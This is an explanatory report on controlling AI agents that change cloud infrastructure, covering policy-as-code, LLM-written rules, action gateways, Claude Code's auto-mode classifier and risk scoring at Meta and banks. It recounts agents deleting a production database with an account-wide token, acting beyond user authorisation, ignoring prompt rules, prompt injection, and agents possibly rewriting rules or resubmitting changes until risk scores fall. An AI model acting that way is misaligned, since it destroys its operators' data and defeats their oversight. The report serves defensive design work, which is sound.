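Most published rules are about security, according to *An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects* by Foalem, Khomh and colleagues (January 2026). They searched GitHub for nine open-source policy tools, found 6,010 candidate projects, and kept 399 after removing duplicates and small or inactive projects. OPA accounted for 62% of the policy files and appeared in 29% of the projects. Kyverno appeared in 21%, and about 85% of projects used only one of the nine tools.

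To see what the rules were for, the researchers randomly sampled 373 of the 12,152 policy files, keeping each tool's share the same. A language model proposed a category for each file, and the researchers reviewed its proposals. They set aside 28 files that contained too little to classify. Security made up 65.4%, and compliance with standards or company requirements made up 21.3%. The rest were for workflow automation, deployment and cost control.

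The security rules include limits on who can use a resource, checks for unsafe settings and bans on storing passwords in files. None of the five main categories is about preventing outages or data loss, although a rule against deleting databases could fit in a security subcategory for harmful actions. A typical set of rules would probably protect a company better against exposing its customer database than against deleting it.

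The sample is weaker evidence about companies' production systems. Tutorials, demonstrations and other documentation made up 37% of the projects, only 17% were for running infrastructure, and private companies may write different rules. Foalem and colleagues counted the rules but didn't measure how many harmful changes the rules stop or how many harmless ones they block.

### How people and models write rules

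Rego is hard to learn. According to *open policy agent*, a guide from env0, a company that sells infrastructure management tools, OPA 1.0 changed Rego's syntax in December 2024 and broke some older rules. Examples copied from the web may therefore no longer run, and language models that learned from them may repeat the old syntax.

Engineers can test a rule before using it by running it on a made-up plan. *Define Open Policy Agent policies for HCP Terraform* explains how to do this for HashiCorp's hosted service. One of its sample rules rejects any run that would apply its plan automatically, so a company can use a written rule to keep a human approval step.

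*ARPACCINO* (Romeo, Arena and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a language model to write rules from plain English. A user might ask it to allow only virtual machines with four processor cores. The system looks up OPA's documentation and writes the rule in Rego. A program checks the rule's syntax, and a human expert accepts or rejects its meaning. OPA then checks a Terraform plan against the rule. If the plan fails, the system edits the infrastructure files and tries again.

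The researchers gave three models the same infrastructure and five instructions of increasing difficulty. They tried each model alone, with access to documentation, and in the full system. The table shows how many of the five rules were correct in both syntax and meaning.

| Model | Alone | With documentation | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (30 billion parameters) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 5 |
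| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Documentation alone did not help the two weaker models, but letting them run a check and correct their mistakes did. Writing a rule was also easier than fixing the infrastructure. In the full system, GPT-4o wrote five correct rules but corrected only one of the three infrastructure files that broke them. These models are now old, and five instructions are too few to give a useful error rate.

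A rule can also have a gap that five instructions on one infrastructure would not reveal. Romeo and colleagues' example rule for the four-core limit checks only the top level of the plan. Many Terraform users group resources into reusable modules, which the plan's summary of values lists separately, so an eight-core machine inside a module would pass.

Larger evaluations have since appeared for rules about access, such as which hospital staff may read prescriptions. In *Prose2Policy (P2P)*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) describe a system they built at Apple to translate such rules into Rego. It accepted 389 written rules, and 95.3% of the Rego versions compiled, meaning OPA could read them. Of the versions that compiled, 98.9% refused a request they should refuse, and 82.2% allowed one they should allow.

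The figure for refusals is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rules refuse everything by default and even a rule that never allowed anything would pass the refusal tests. The system also wrote its own tests, using the same interpretation of the statement that it used for the rule. If it interpreted "nurses" as all staff, the test could repeat the mistake and the rule would pass. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy blame most failures to allow valid requests on badly generated tests rather than bad rules. They plan to have a different model or a person write the tests.

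The same two engineers set a stricter standard in September. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) counts a rule as correct only if it compiles, satisfies a style checker and passes both kinds of test. Their system, which breaks each statement into parts and checks them against a list of permitted terms, produced correct rules for 50.3% of 372 statements, compared with 15.3% for the same model with a single prompt.

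With a single prompt, the model got 62.5% of prohibitions wrong. A common mistake was to write the standard line that refuses everything by default but leave out the specific ban. The result compiles and passes the style check, but the ban is never enforced. Other rules dropped a condition such as "for their team", or gave everyone in a job role the access meant for one person. The fuller system got 12.5% of prohibitions wrong. Both percentages would fit a sample of only eight prohibitions, so they may be imprecise.

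A missing ban would be just as serious in an infrastructure rule, and hard to notice. Most plans are harmless, so a deletion rule that never fires returns the same empty list as a working one nearly every day. It is also unsafe to trust generated code just because it runs. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) tested seven models on 17 tasks and found that valid syntax, a working plan and compliance with security rules were partly independent, and that none reliably predicted the others.

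### Checking a generated rule

Programs can check a generated rule's syntax and style, but someone who knows the systems it will protect has to check its meaning. ARPaCCino leaves this to its human expert, and Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy also call for human validation where security is critical. Reading the rule helps, but the four-core example shows how easily a reader could miss a gap. It is safer to write a few invented plans, decide which should pass, and only then run the rule on them.

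For the deletion rule, the plans might include the storage edit and deletions of a staging database, an unlabelled database and a retired production database. The rule handles the storage edit and the staging database correctly, but it wrongly allows deletion of the unlabelled database and wrongly blocks deletion of the retired one. The reviewer can then tighten the rule, add an exception or require human review for such cases before an agent encounters them. Testing the rule on real plans without enforcing it would find cases that nobody had thought of.

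The agent that proposes changes should not be able to edit the rules, since the easiest way to get past a refusal may be to rewrite the rule behind it. ARPaCCino both writes the rules and changes the infrastructure to satisfy them, so the separation of duties depends entirely on the human expert. Companies can instead keep the rules in a separate set of files and require a person to approve every edit. This still requires human review, but far less of it, because an hour spent on one rule is equivalent to only six ten-minute plan reviews, and the rule then applies to all 600 changes a day.

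## Checking each action an agent takes

A rule that checks plans cannot stop an agent that acts without one, as happened at PocketOS. Agents also write small scripts and run them immediately. Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch* (2026) points out that code review is little help with a script written only a second earlier. The article adds that a production script that only reads a log file generally has the same permissions as one that deletes it. Companies that let agents work this way need to check each action just before it happens.

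### One call through a gateway

An action gateway is a program that sits between an agent and its tools. It checks each call with a policy engine and forwards the call only if the policy allows it. Amazon sells a gateway as part of AgentCore, its platform for running agents, and added a policy check to the gateway in December 2025. According to Amazon, the check takes milliseconds.

Suppose the cost-cutting agent no longer edits Terraform files and calls the cloud provider's tools instead. It creates a smaller customer database and then tries to delete the old one:

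```json
{ "tool": "delete_database", "input": { "name": "customers" } }
```

This is too little information for a decision, so the gateway fills in the rest:

```
principal:  Agent "cost-saver"
action:     delete_database
resource:   Database "customers"  (env: production)
context:    14:05 on a weekday, no open ticket
```

The principal is whoever requests the action. The gateway should identify the principal from the agent's login and take the production label from the company's inventory. If the agent could supply either one, it could claim to be a different agent or describe the customer database as a staging copy. The context covers anything else a rule might depend on, such as the time or the amount of money involved.

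The policy engine checks these four items against its rules and, in this case, denies the call. The gateway sends the agent an error, and the provider never receives the call.

### Permissions and prohibitions in Cedar

AgentCore's rules are in Cedar, an open-source language for permissions that Amazon released in 2023. Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026), in *Prove It, Part 2*, an AWS post aimed at start-ups, give its two main principles. Cedar refuses any action that no rule permits, and a prohibition always overrides a permission. A simplified set of rules for the cost-cutting agent might be:

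```cedar
permit (
  principal == Agent::"cost-saver",
  action == Action::"create_database",
  resource
);

permit (
  principal == Agent::"cost-saver",
  action == Action::"delete_database",
  resource
) when { resource has env && resource.env == "staging" };

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"delete_database",
  resource
) when { resource has env && resource.env == "production" };
```

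The agent may create databases and delete staging ones. The last rule bans everyone from deleting a production database. At first this ban seems redundant, because no rule permits such a deletion anyway. It becomes important when somebody adds a careless permission. For example, an engineer preparing a weekend clean-up might let the agent do anything to anything:

```cedar
permit (principal == Agent::"cost-saver", action, resource);
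```

| What the agent tries to do | Original rules | With the weekend permission |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a staging database | Allowed | Allowed |
| Delete an unlabelled database | Refused | Allowed |
| Delete `customers` | Refused | Refused |
| Restart a web server | Refused | Allowed |

Cedar denies actions by default, so it protects unlabelled databases until someone grants a permission that is too broad. The Rego rule for Terraform plans allowed changes by default, which left those databases unprotected.

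Denial by default also causes false alarms. Under the original rules, the agent cannot restart a stuck web server because nobody thought to permit it. And because a ban overrides any permission, adding a permission is not enough to let the agent delete a retired production database. An engineer has to write an exception into the ban or change the database's label.

### Keeping the real keys from the agent

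A gateway can't block an action if the agent has another way to reach the provider. At PocketOS, the agent found a token that covered the customer's entire account. A company can reduce this risk by giving each agent a credential that works only for the actions its job requires. The provider will then refuse a deletion that isn't part of that job, even if the gateway lets it through. Kiro, by contrast, reportedly had the same permissions as the engineer running it.

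Credentials can also be short-lived. If tokens expire after fifteen minutes, an agent can't use one that somebody left in a file last month. But PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, so short-lived tokens still need narrow permissions.

Keeping the real key from the agent is safer still. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes an open-source sandbox from AWS, a closed environment where an agent can work without reaching the rest of the machine. For keys the company has configured, the agent holds only a placeholder, and a network gateway swaps in the real key as a request leaves. If the agent prints its settings, it sees only the placeholder. Marc Brooker of AWS wrote that the sandbox is meant to make the policy check "the only way out of the box".

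The check has to be outside the agent because a language model may not follow its instructions. Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* notes that an agent can ignore or work around a rule that exists only in its prompt. An attacker may also plant instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. TechRepublic's *AWS Rex Is a Big Step for Agentic AI Security* quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and quotes a similar admission from Anthropic. Agents have also got past technical restrictions, so companies need to test and monitor the outside check.

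Brooker acknowledges that Strands Box depends on a lot of code working correctly, and that a bug could let an action bypass the policy. Its rules also do not cover files the user has given the agent direct access to. It is an early version that runs only on Macs with Apple chips, so for now it suits an engineer's laptop better than a company's servers.

Another AWS tool, Trusted Remote Execution (Rex), runs its checks on the machine the agent is changing. According to Help Net Security, Rex checks every file a script opens and every network call it makes against a Cedar policy before the operating system acts. A policy could let an agent restart a service and read its logs but not delete them.

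### How AWS drafts and approves rules

With AgentCore Policy, a company can write its own Cedar rules or describe a rule in ordinary English, such as Amazon's example of blocking refunds above $1,000. A language model translates the description, and a separate program checks the result before the company starts using it. Buliani and colleagues say this program looks for rules that allow everything, refuse everything, or have no effect. It would probably flag the weekend permission. It is less likely to detect a ban that the model left out, which was a common mistake in Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's tests.

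AWS Greenlight, which Amazon announced on 1 December 2026 and offers as a preview, automates more of this work. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, Greenlight first denies an agent every tool and network destination, and the company chooses which to connect. A language model then drafts rules from material the company selects, such as procedures, security standards and logs of the agent's earlier calls. Greenlight flags conflicting rules and looks for routes to anything outside the agent's approved access.

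Before accepting a rule, staff can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. For example, they might find that a proposed ban on deleting databases would also have stopped 40 routine clean-ups of test databases last month. Once they approve the rules, Greenlight sends them to the AgentCore gateway or Strands Box, which enforces them. Greenlight later proposes changes to the rules based on the agent's activity, and staff review those too.

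Rules drafted from logs need particular care because a log records what an agent did, which may not be what it should have done. If an agent has deleted old snapshots without a ticket for months and nobody has objected, a model might well draft a rule that permits such deletions. NSync, the drift-repair agent, had a similar problem.

Amazon says companies can create rules in minutes or hours. But Shawn Bice, the AWS vice-president in charge of AI services, declined to give Computertrends a general estimate of how much time and money it takes to turn a company's policies into rules for agents. He said legal and finance teams each have requirements, which may contradict each other. Greenlight can point out a contradiction, but people have to resolve it.

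Buliani and colleagues leave this effort out of their cost comparison for a related AWS product, which checks chatbot answers against a company's policies. They estimate that a reviewer costs $40 an hour and checks 50 answers in that time, so reviewing 100,000 answers a month would cost $80,000. The automated check would cost $13.60, but that figure excludes the time people spend writing the policy and dealing with answers that fail.

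### Searching for a request that breaks a requirement

Greenlight's main selling point is automated reasoning, which uses logic to establish whether a statement holds in every case that a model of the system allows. For permissions, this means searching for any request that the rules would allow but a stated requirement forbids. Suppose the requirement is that no agent may delete a production database. Writing q for a request, the search is:

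```
allowed(q) = some permit rule matches q
             AND no forbid rule matches q

find any q where
    allowed(q)
    AND action(q) = delete_database
    AND env(q) = production
```

A program called a solver looks for values that satisfy all these conditions at once. With the Cedar ban in place, no such values exist, because any request that met the last two conditions would match the `forbid` rule and fail the first. This proves that the requirement holds for every agent, hour and database name. Tests cover only the requests somebody thought to try, and 20 yes-or-no facts about a request give more than a million combinations.

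The search is more informative when the requirement is closer to what the company cares about, such as keeping customer records. Suppose each database in the model also has a field for whether it contains customer records, and the requirement is that no agent may delete a database that contains them. With the weekend permission in force, the solver finds a counterexample in which an agent asks to delete an unlabelled database that contains customer records. The engineer can fix this by banning deletion of anything without a staging label. The solver then finds another counterexample, in which someone has copied real customer records into a staging database. The company has to decide whether an agent may delete that database.

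AWS has used automated reasoning for more than a decade. One AWS tool uses it to work out who can reach a company's resources, and another uses it to check whether a storage area is open to the internet. Automated reasoning suits these questions well because AWS defines what each permission and network setting means.

### What the proof assumes

At the launch, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said the logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation" and no way for an agent to break a specified rule, according to ITWeb. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, reported a similar promise of "100% certainty". In its announcement, quoted in TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'*, AWS claimed that Greenlight's accuracy means agents "can be trusted with even high-stakes tasks".

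Bice was more careful, telling Computertrends that the proof holds only for the policies and the system an organisation has specified and modelled. He called Greenlight one tool among several and said there was no miracle cure for AI safety. He also leads AWS's Automated Reasoning Group, so his account is probably the better guide to what the product can do.

A solver can reason correctly from a wrong model of the system. Suppose the company gives its agent a tool called `resize_database`, which edits the Terraform file and applies the change. Whoever builds the model assumes that resizing keeps the data. The solver proves that no agent can delete a production database, and the gateway enforces the rules correctly. The agent then asks to resize the customer database from 500 gigabytes to 200. The gateway allows it, and Terraform deletes the database and creates an empty one in its place.

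The proof also depends on correct labels and on every action passing through the gateway. It does not establish that the formal rule matches the intended meaning of the English one. That match depends on a language model and on the people who approve its work, so the rule could still be misinterpreted.

AWS tries to reduce this risk in its product for chatbot answers by having several models translate the same text. If their versions differ in meaning, the system flags the text as ambiguous, but the models may all make the same mistake. Buliani and colleagues write that in a test on a Carnegie Mellon dataset, more than 99% of the answers the system marked as valid were valid. This vendor figure is for question answering and doesn't measure how often a model misreads a rule about deleting databases.

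### Garman's thousand steps

Garman's case for Greenlight included a calculation. ITWeb quotes him as saying that a 0.1% error rate over 1,000 loops gives "about a 35% success rate". The formula is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

so his figure is slightly low but close enough. It assumes that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the whole task.

Both assumptions may be wrong. Errors can arrive in groups, because an agent that misreads a label may misuse it several times. If errors came in bursts of ten at the same average rate of 0.1%, about 90% of runs would have no errors. Many errors are also harmless. For example, an agent that mistypes a command usually gets an error message and tries again. If only one error in ten did lasting damage, about 90% of runs would succeed.

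The calculation is also a weaker argument for enforcing rules than it appears, because some errors break no rule. If half of the errors broke a rule, and the gateway stopped every one of those without derailing the task, the success rate would rise from 37% to 61%, but nearly four runs in ten would still fail.

In Computertrends, Bice calculated that if an agent made 100,000 changes to airline bookings a day and got 1% of them wrong, it could strand 1,000 passengers. InfoCom's *Shawn Bice, VP of AI Services AWS* (2026) reports his view that even 99.9% accuracy may not be enough at that scale. His calculation doesn't assume that errors are independent, because their average number is the same whether they arrive singly or in groups. A company with 600 infrastructure changes a day and a 0.1% error rate should expect about four faulty changes a week.

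### From an instruction to a system action

Many companies already write rules for their agents, but in ordinary language. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the instruction files that 64 popular GitHub projects give to coding agents. They extracted 2,116 statements and classed 64% as policies, which require, forbid or set conditions on something the agent does. The rest were descriptions, such as which programming language a project uses.

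About 83% of the policies concerned something that a program could in principle observe, such as a command or the contents of a file. But only about a quarter of these contained all the information needed to enforce them. "Run the full test suite before committing" is clear to a person who knows the project, but an automated check has to specify which command runs the tests and exclude any test run from before the latest edit. Some rules, such as a ban on updating dependencies "without approval", depended on the current task.

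One project told its agent never to delete data in R2, Cloudflare's cloud storage, and explained that a folder on the machine was connected directly to it. Without that explanation, an agent might mistake the folder for a local copy and empty it to free space. The enforceable version of the rule blocks deletion of anything under `/data/moltbot`.

Zheng and colleagues built ActPlane, a system in which an agent translates such instructions into precise rules that the operating system enforces. An AI agent wrote rules that compiled for all 607 policies ActPlane is meant to handle, at under three cents each, though a rule that compiles can still be wrong.

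For their main test, the researchers used 38 of the policies and prepared 190 records of an agent at work. The agent broke a policy in 114 of these and did something harmless in the other 76, sometimes deliberately close to a violation. The researchers replayed each record with a different check switched on and let the agent respond. They counted a violation as corrected if the check detected it and the agent then complied.

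| Check | Violations corrected (of 114) | Harmless cases obstructed (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
| A language model judging each tool call | 44 | 28 |
| Fixed text patterns applied to tool calls | 38 | 28 |
| Tracking data between tool calls | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane, without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane, with explanations | 86 | 18 |

The first three checks did about as well as ActPlane when the agent broke a policy directly through a tool. They did much worse when a program started by the tool took the forbidden action, because they examine only the call that starts the program. An action gateway has the same weakness if one of its tools can run arbitrary programs.

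ActPlane detected about three-quarters of the violations whether or not it explained its refusals. Agents complied less than a third of the time after a refusal without an explanation, but in nearly every case when they received one, such as a message to run the tests first. ActPlane also obstructed almost a quarter of the harmless cases, mostly because the translated rules were too broad. Another language model judged the outcomes, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

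The checks slowed the agent's work by 1.9%. Building the Linux kernel, a heavier job, took up to 8.4% longer. By comparison, ten minutes of human review would make a one-minute change take eleven times as long.

The researchers also tested ActPlane on 361 office and personal-assistant tasks that invite an agent to do something unsafe. Without ActPlane, the agent acted unsafely in 106 of them. ActPlane stopped 78 of these and missed 28. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. Some of the misses were changes inside another service, such as an edit to a database, which ActPlane could not observe from the agent's machine. Deleting a cloud database also happens on the provider's computers, so a company would need to check the request at a gateway or at the provider.

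### Permitted actions that add up to harm

The agent's workaround for the Terraform rule also gets past the Cedar rules. The agent is allowed to create the empty database `customers_small`, and if it has permission to update the application's settings, it can connect the shop to that database. Each call is reasonable on its own, and agents need to make both kinds, so a check that evaluates one call at a time will allow both.

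To catch violations that involve several actions, a policy engine has to remember what the agent has already done. In ActPlane's study, 16% of the policies depended on several events, and 81% of projects had at least one such policy. ActPlane marks a process that reads a protected file, then marks whatever that process writes or starts. A rule can then block anything marked from connecting to the internet, even though reading the file and using the internet are each allowed separately.

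Strands Box keeps a history of the agent's actions instead. According to Help Net Security, a rule can block web requests after the agent has read from a folder of customer data, or limit its payments to $100 a day. For the shop, a similar rule could still allow a proper migration but forbid pointing an application at a new database until a job has finished copying the records.

Someone still has to foresee the combination. A history also includes only the actions that go through the checks writing to it. If one agent creates the database and another, in a separate sandbox, changes the application's settings, each history may contain only one of the two steps. Greenlight does not yet support multi-agent systems, though AWS plans to add this.

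### Allow, deny or ask a person

An engine that can only allow or refuse has to treat an unfamiliar action as either safe or forbidden. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a system that can also send the action to a person for review. A ban overrides everything else, as in Cedar. If no ban applies, VeriWeave sends the action for review when a rule calls for it, no rule covers the action, or required evidence is missing, and otherwise allows it.

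The evidence must be of the type the rule requires, so if a rule calls for an approved change ticket, no number of other documents can replace it. VeriWeave also checks whether each item is current, signed and from a reliable source, which makes it harder for an agent to get a change through by citing an old ticket. A rule can require human review even when the evidence meets every requirement. In the researchers' example, one rule does this for production deployments.

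On 60,000 artificial cases, VeriWeave made the right decision 98.9% of the time and never allowed an action it should have stopped. With the evidence check switched off, it wrongly allowed 29% of cases. But the answer key used the same ideas about evidence and review as VeriWeave, so the high score mostly shows that the program does what its designers intended.

A smaller test used 150 invented scenarios based on EU and Austrian regulations, a third of them about company IT. Two people labelled the scenarios independently and agreed on every one. VeriWeave's decisions matched their labels in 80% of the scenarios. Of the 80 actions that the labellers would have allowed, it sent 30 for review. It made no other errors. OPA and Cedar, with equivalent rules, had the same score and made the same kind of error, so the rules probably caused the errors rather than any of the three engines.

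At that rate, people would have to review 225 of 600 harmless changes a day. If each person reviewed 36 a day, that would take seven reviewers instead of 17. The real proportion would depend on the company's rules and how many of its changes are routine.

The researchers gave the same scenarios to Gemma 4, a language model from Google, and its decisions matched the labellers' in 97% of them. It sent only one harmless action for human review and allowed nothing that the labellers would have stopped, but it sent three forbidden actions for review instead of refusing them.

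## AI reviewers and risk scores

A language model can review a change that no written rule covers, because it can compare what the change would do with what the user asked for. In the VeriWeave test, Gemma 4 agreed with the human labellers more often than any policy engine did. Companies now use models in two ways. An AI reviewer judges a change or action and allows it, blocks it or passes it to a person. A risk score estimates how likely a change is to cause an incident, and the company sets the highest score it will accept.

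### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before running a command or editing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these prompts and describes the AI reviewer that now replaces most of them. Some approvals probably came from approval fatigue, but most of the requests were probably harmless.

In Claude Code, many actions skip review. The agent can read and search files, which changes nothing, and edit files inside the project folder, where version control can undo mistakes. Most other actions, including cloud commands, go to a classifier that labels them safe or unsafe. The classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, which could persuade the classifier to allow a bad action, and the results of tool calls,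 which might contain an attacker's instructions.

The classifier starts with a quick check that gives a yes-or-no answer and blocks when in doubt. If the quick check blocks an action, a more careful check looks at the same material, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. Anthropic sets the threshold for blocking in words, through the classifier's instructions and more than twenty rules about what to block. These rules cover mass deletion of cloud storage, searching for usable credentials and running production deployments. Users can add rules and list the systems they trust.

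When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the session.

| Check | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Data theft attempts missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
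| Quick and careful checks together | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 10,000 actions are real tool calls from Anthropic's employees. The 52 overeager actions, in which Claude went further than the user had authorised, are also real. Anthropic generated the data theft attempts artificially. The careful check removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through some dangerous actions that the quick check had stopped.

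The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. All 52 were cases that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so they don't measure how often both the classifier and people miss a dangerous action.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history.

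The storage edit from 500 to 200 gigabytes would be a hard case for this design. The agent changes the number in a project file, which needs no check, and then runs `terraform apply`. The classifier receives that command but not Terraform's plan, which Anthropic's filter removes because it is the result of a tool call. The classifier might still block the command as a production deployment. But if the user had written "apply it when you're done", the classifier would have to infer from the edit alone that the database will be deleted. Anthropic has since begun giving the classifier some facts about the current state of the code before a destructive command. A company that builds its own reviewer could similarly give it the plan's list of deletions.

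### Testing auto mode against people

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026. By then, users were approving 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had also paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they knew only as a coding study. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

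The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed only six that testers refused. The share of dangerous commands that testers caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is the most direct comparison available, but it probably understates what a careful engineer would catch. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they did not risk losing their own customer database. People in the studies by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues blocked a far larger share of harmful requests, though such requests were also much more common there. Anthropic does not report how often its testers refused harmless commands, so there is no human false-alarm rate to compare with auto mode's.

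People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed before starting a task, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections must have been about taste rather than safety, but the difference gives some support to reviewing one whole Terraform plan instead of fifty separate commands.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, so auto mode may not have caused the difference.

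Anthropic, which sells auto mode, still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In an earlier account, it described auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate reviewer produces mostly false alarms when harmful changes are rare. Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes, of which 50 are harmful. Its AI reviewer catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore catches 45, misses 5 and raises about 100 false alarms, so only about 31% of its flags are right. The general formula is

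share of flags that are right = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of changes that are harmful, c is the share of harmful changes that the reviewer catches, and f is the share of harmless changes that it flags. If only 5 of the 10,000 changes were harmful, the same reviewer would be right about 4% of the time.

People would need about 12 hours to check all 145 flags at five minutes each, compared with 1,667 hours to read all 10,000 changes at ten minutes each. At 600 changes a day, the 10,000 changes would arrive over nearly 17 days, so one person could easily check the flags.

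But that person also makes mistakes. If they approved a quarter of the harmful changes the reviewer had flagged, as the volunteers with the best screen did in the study by Hossain and colleagues, they would stop only 34 of the 45, and 16 harmful changes would reach production instead of 5. A company can prevent some of these mistakes by blocking flagged changes automatically, but that would also stop about 100 harmless changes.

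### Meta's Diff Risk Score

Meta calls a proposed code change a diff. It developed its Diff Risk Score to let some diffs through during code freezes, busy periods when the company normally stops releasing new code. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta trained a language model on past diffs, each labeled by whether it had caused a severe incident. The model takes a new diff's title, test plan and code changes, and outputs the probability of the incident label.

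Meta blocked the riskiest 5% of diffs at weekends, when fewer engineers were available to repair damage, and 10% or 50% when an incident would affect more users. Anyone whose diff was blocked could wait for the freeze to end, rework the diff or ask a manager for an exception.

Abreu and colleagues tested the model on 181,052 later diffs, with 305 severe incidents among them. It caught 26.2% of the incidents by blocking 5% of the diffs, 42.3% by blocking 10%, and 88.5% by blocking half. An older statistical model, which used about a dozen facts such as the number of files changed and the author's experience, caught 18.7%, 27.9% and 84.6% at the same blocking rates.

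At the 10% threshold, the language model blocked about 18,100 diffs and caught 129 incidents, so about one blocked diff in 140 was harmful. That rate is acceptable during a freeze, when Meta would otherwise have blocked all of them, but it would be a poor use of reviewers' time on an ordinary day.

By August 2025 Meta had found 19 uses for its risk tools. Meta (2025) reported that during one sensitive period in 2024 it had released more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have stopped, "with minimal production impact". Its models for configuration changes, which are closer to infrastructure changes, were at an earlier stage.

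Meta now also uses the score to decide which diffs can skip human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, called RADAR. In some organisations within Meta, a diff from an AI agent must score among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if it comes from an approved automated task with a good safety record. An AI reviewer then reads the code and must judge every part of the change safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Diffs that fail go to a person. RADAR releases the others after a delay, during which a person can still reject them.

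RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 diffs and released about 331,000. The incident rate for the diffs it reviewed was one-fiftieth of the rate for other diffs, and the revert rate was one-third. RADAR selects low-risk diffs, which would cause fewer incidents even if nobody reviewed them, so these rates do not show that it reviews better than people do. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign diffs at random. They also mention catching 60% of incident-causing diffs by flagging 10% of all diffs, but this is an example of what the score is meant to achieve, not a test result.

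*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a randomised trial at Meta on 15,794 diffs from the riskiest 5%. About half of the diffs got an extra reviewer, and their authors saw a warning if they tried to release them without approval, though they could bypass it by giving a reason. Compared with the other group, the proportion of these diffs whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold was 9.56% higher, and authors abandoned 13% more of them. The time from publication to release was only 0.45% longer.

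The trial did not measure incidents, and it left out configuration changes. A lower score may mean that the author made the change safer, or only made it look more like past changes that caused no trouble. These two explanations would be harder to tell apart with agents, because an agent can rewrite a change and its test plan many times until the score falls.

### Results on infrastructure changes

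Two banks have published measurements that include infrastructure, and both used simpler statistical models instead of a language model's verdict. In *SENTRY*, Arulpragasam, Henrysson and colleagues (2026) describe a risk score for software and infrastructure changes at the Royal Bank of Canada. They rejected a language model as the scorer because its answers to the same question can vary and an auditor cannot trace how it reached them.

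SENTRY uses 28 facts about a change, such as how important the application is, how many other systems depend on it and how many incidents it has had recently. One fact comes from a search for similar past changes and the incidents they caused. SENTRY outputs a probability and labels the change high-risk at 0.90 or above, and medium-risk above a lower threshold that it sets during training. The label goes to the people who approve the change, and SENTRY does not block changes itself. The bank has about four approvers for each change, and a review takes ten minutes on average.

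In a test on 203 changes, SENTRY flagged 22 of the 35 that had caused major incidents, or 63%. The bank's existing method, a questionnaire that people fill in about their own changes, catches about 20%. SENTRY also flagged 18 harmless changes, so 55% of its flags were right. But 17% of the changes in the test were harmful, far more than in ordinary work. The FCA found that 1.6% of changes at financial firms caused incidents. At that rate, only about 9% of SENTRY's flags would be right. The real figure would probably be lower, because SENTRY predicts only major incidents.

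*Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) tested risk scoring at a realistic rate of harm. It studied 175,000 changes to hardware, networks and software at the Dutch bank ING over one year, 2.4% of which caused a high-priority incident. Of the changes that the bank's existing scoring rules flagged, only 4% caused such an incident. For the three models the researchers trained, the figure was between 2% and 5%, so the weakest did little better than picking changes at random.

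Kapel and colleagues also report a "weighted recall" of up to 0.93. By their formula, this is the share of all changes that the model classified correctly, not the share of harmful changes it caught, and a program that never flagged anything would also score above 0.9. They recommend using the risk scores to rank changes for attention. One of their models would rank a harmful change above a harmless one 71% of the time, compared with 55% for the existing rules.

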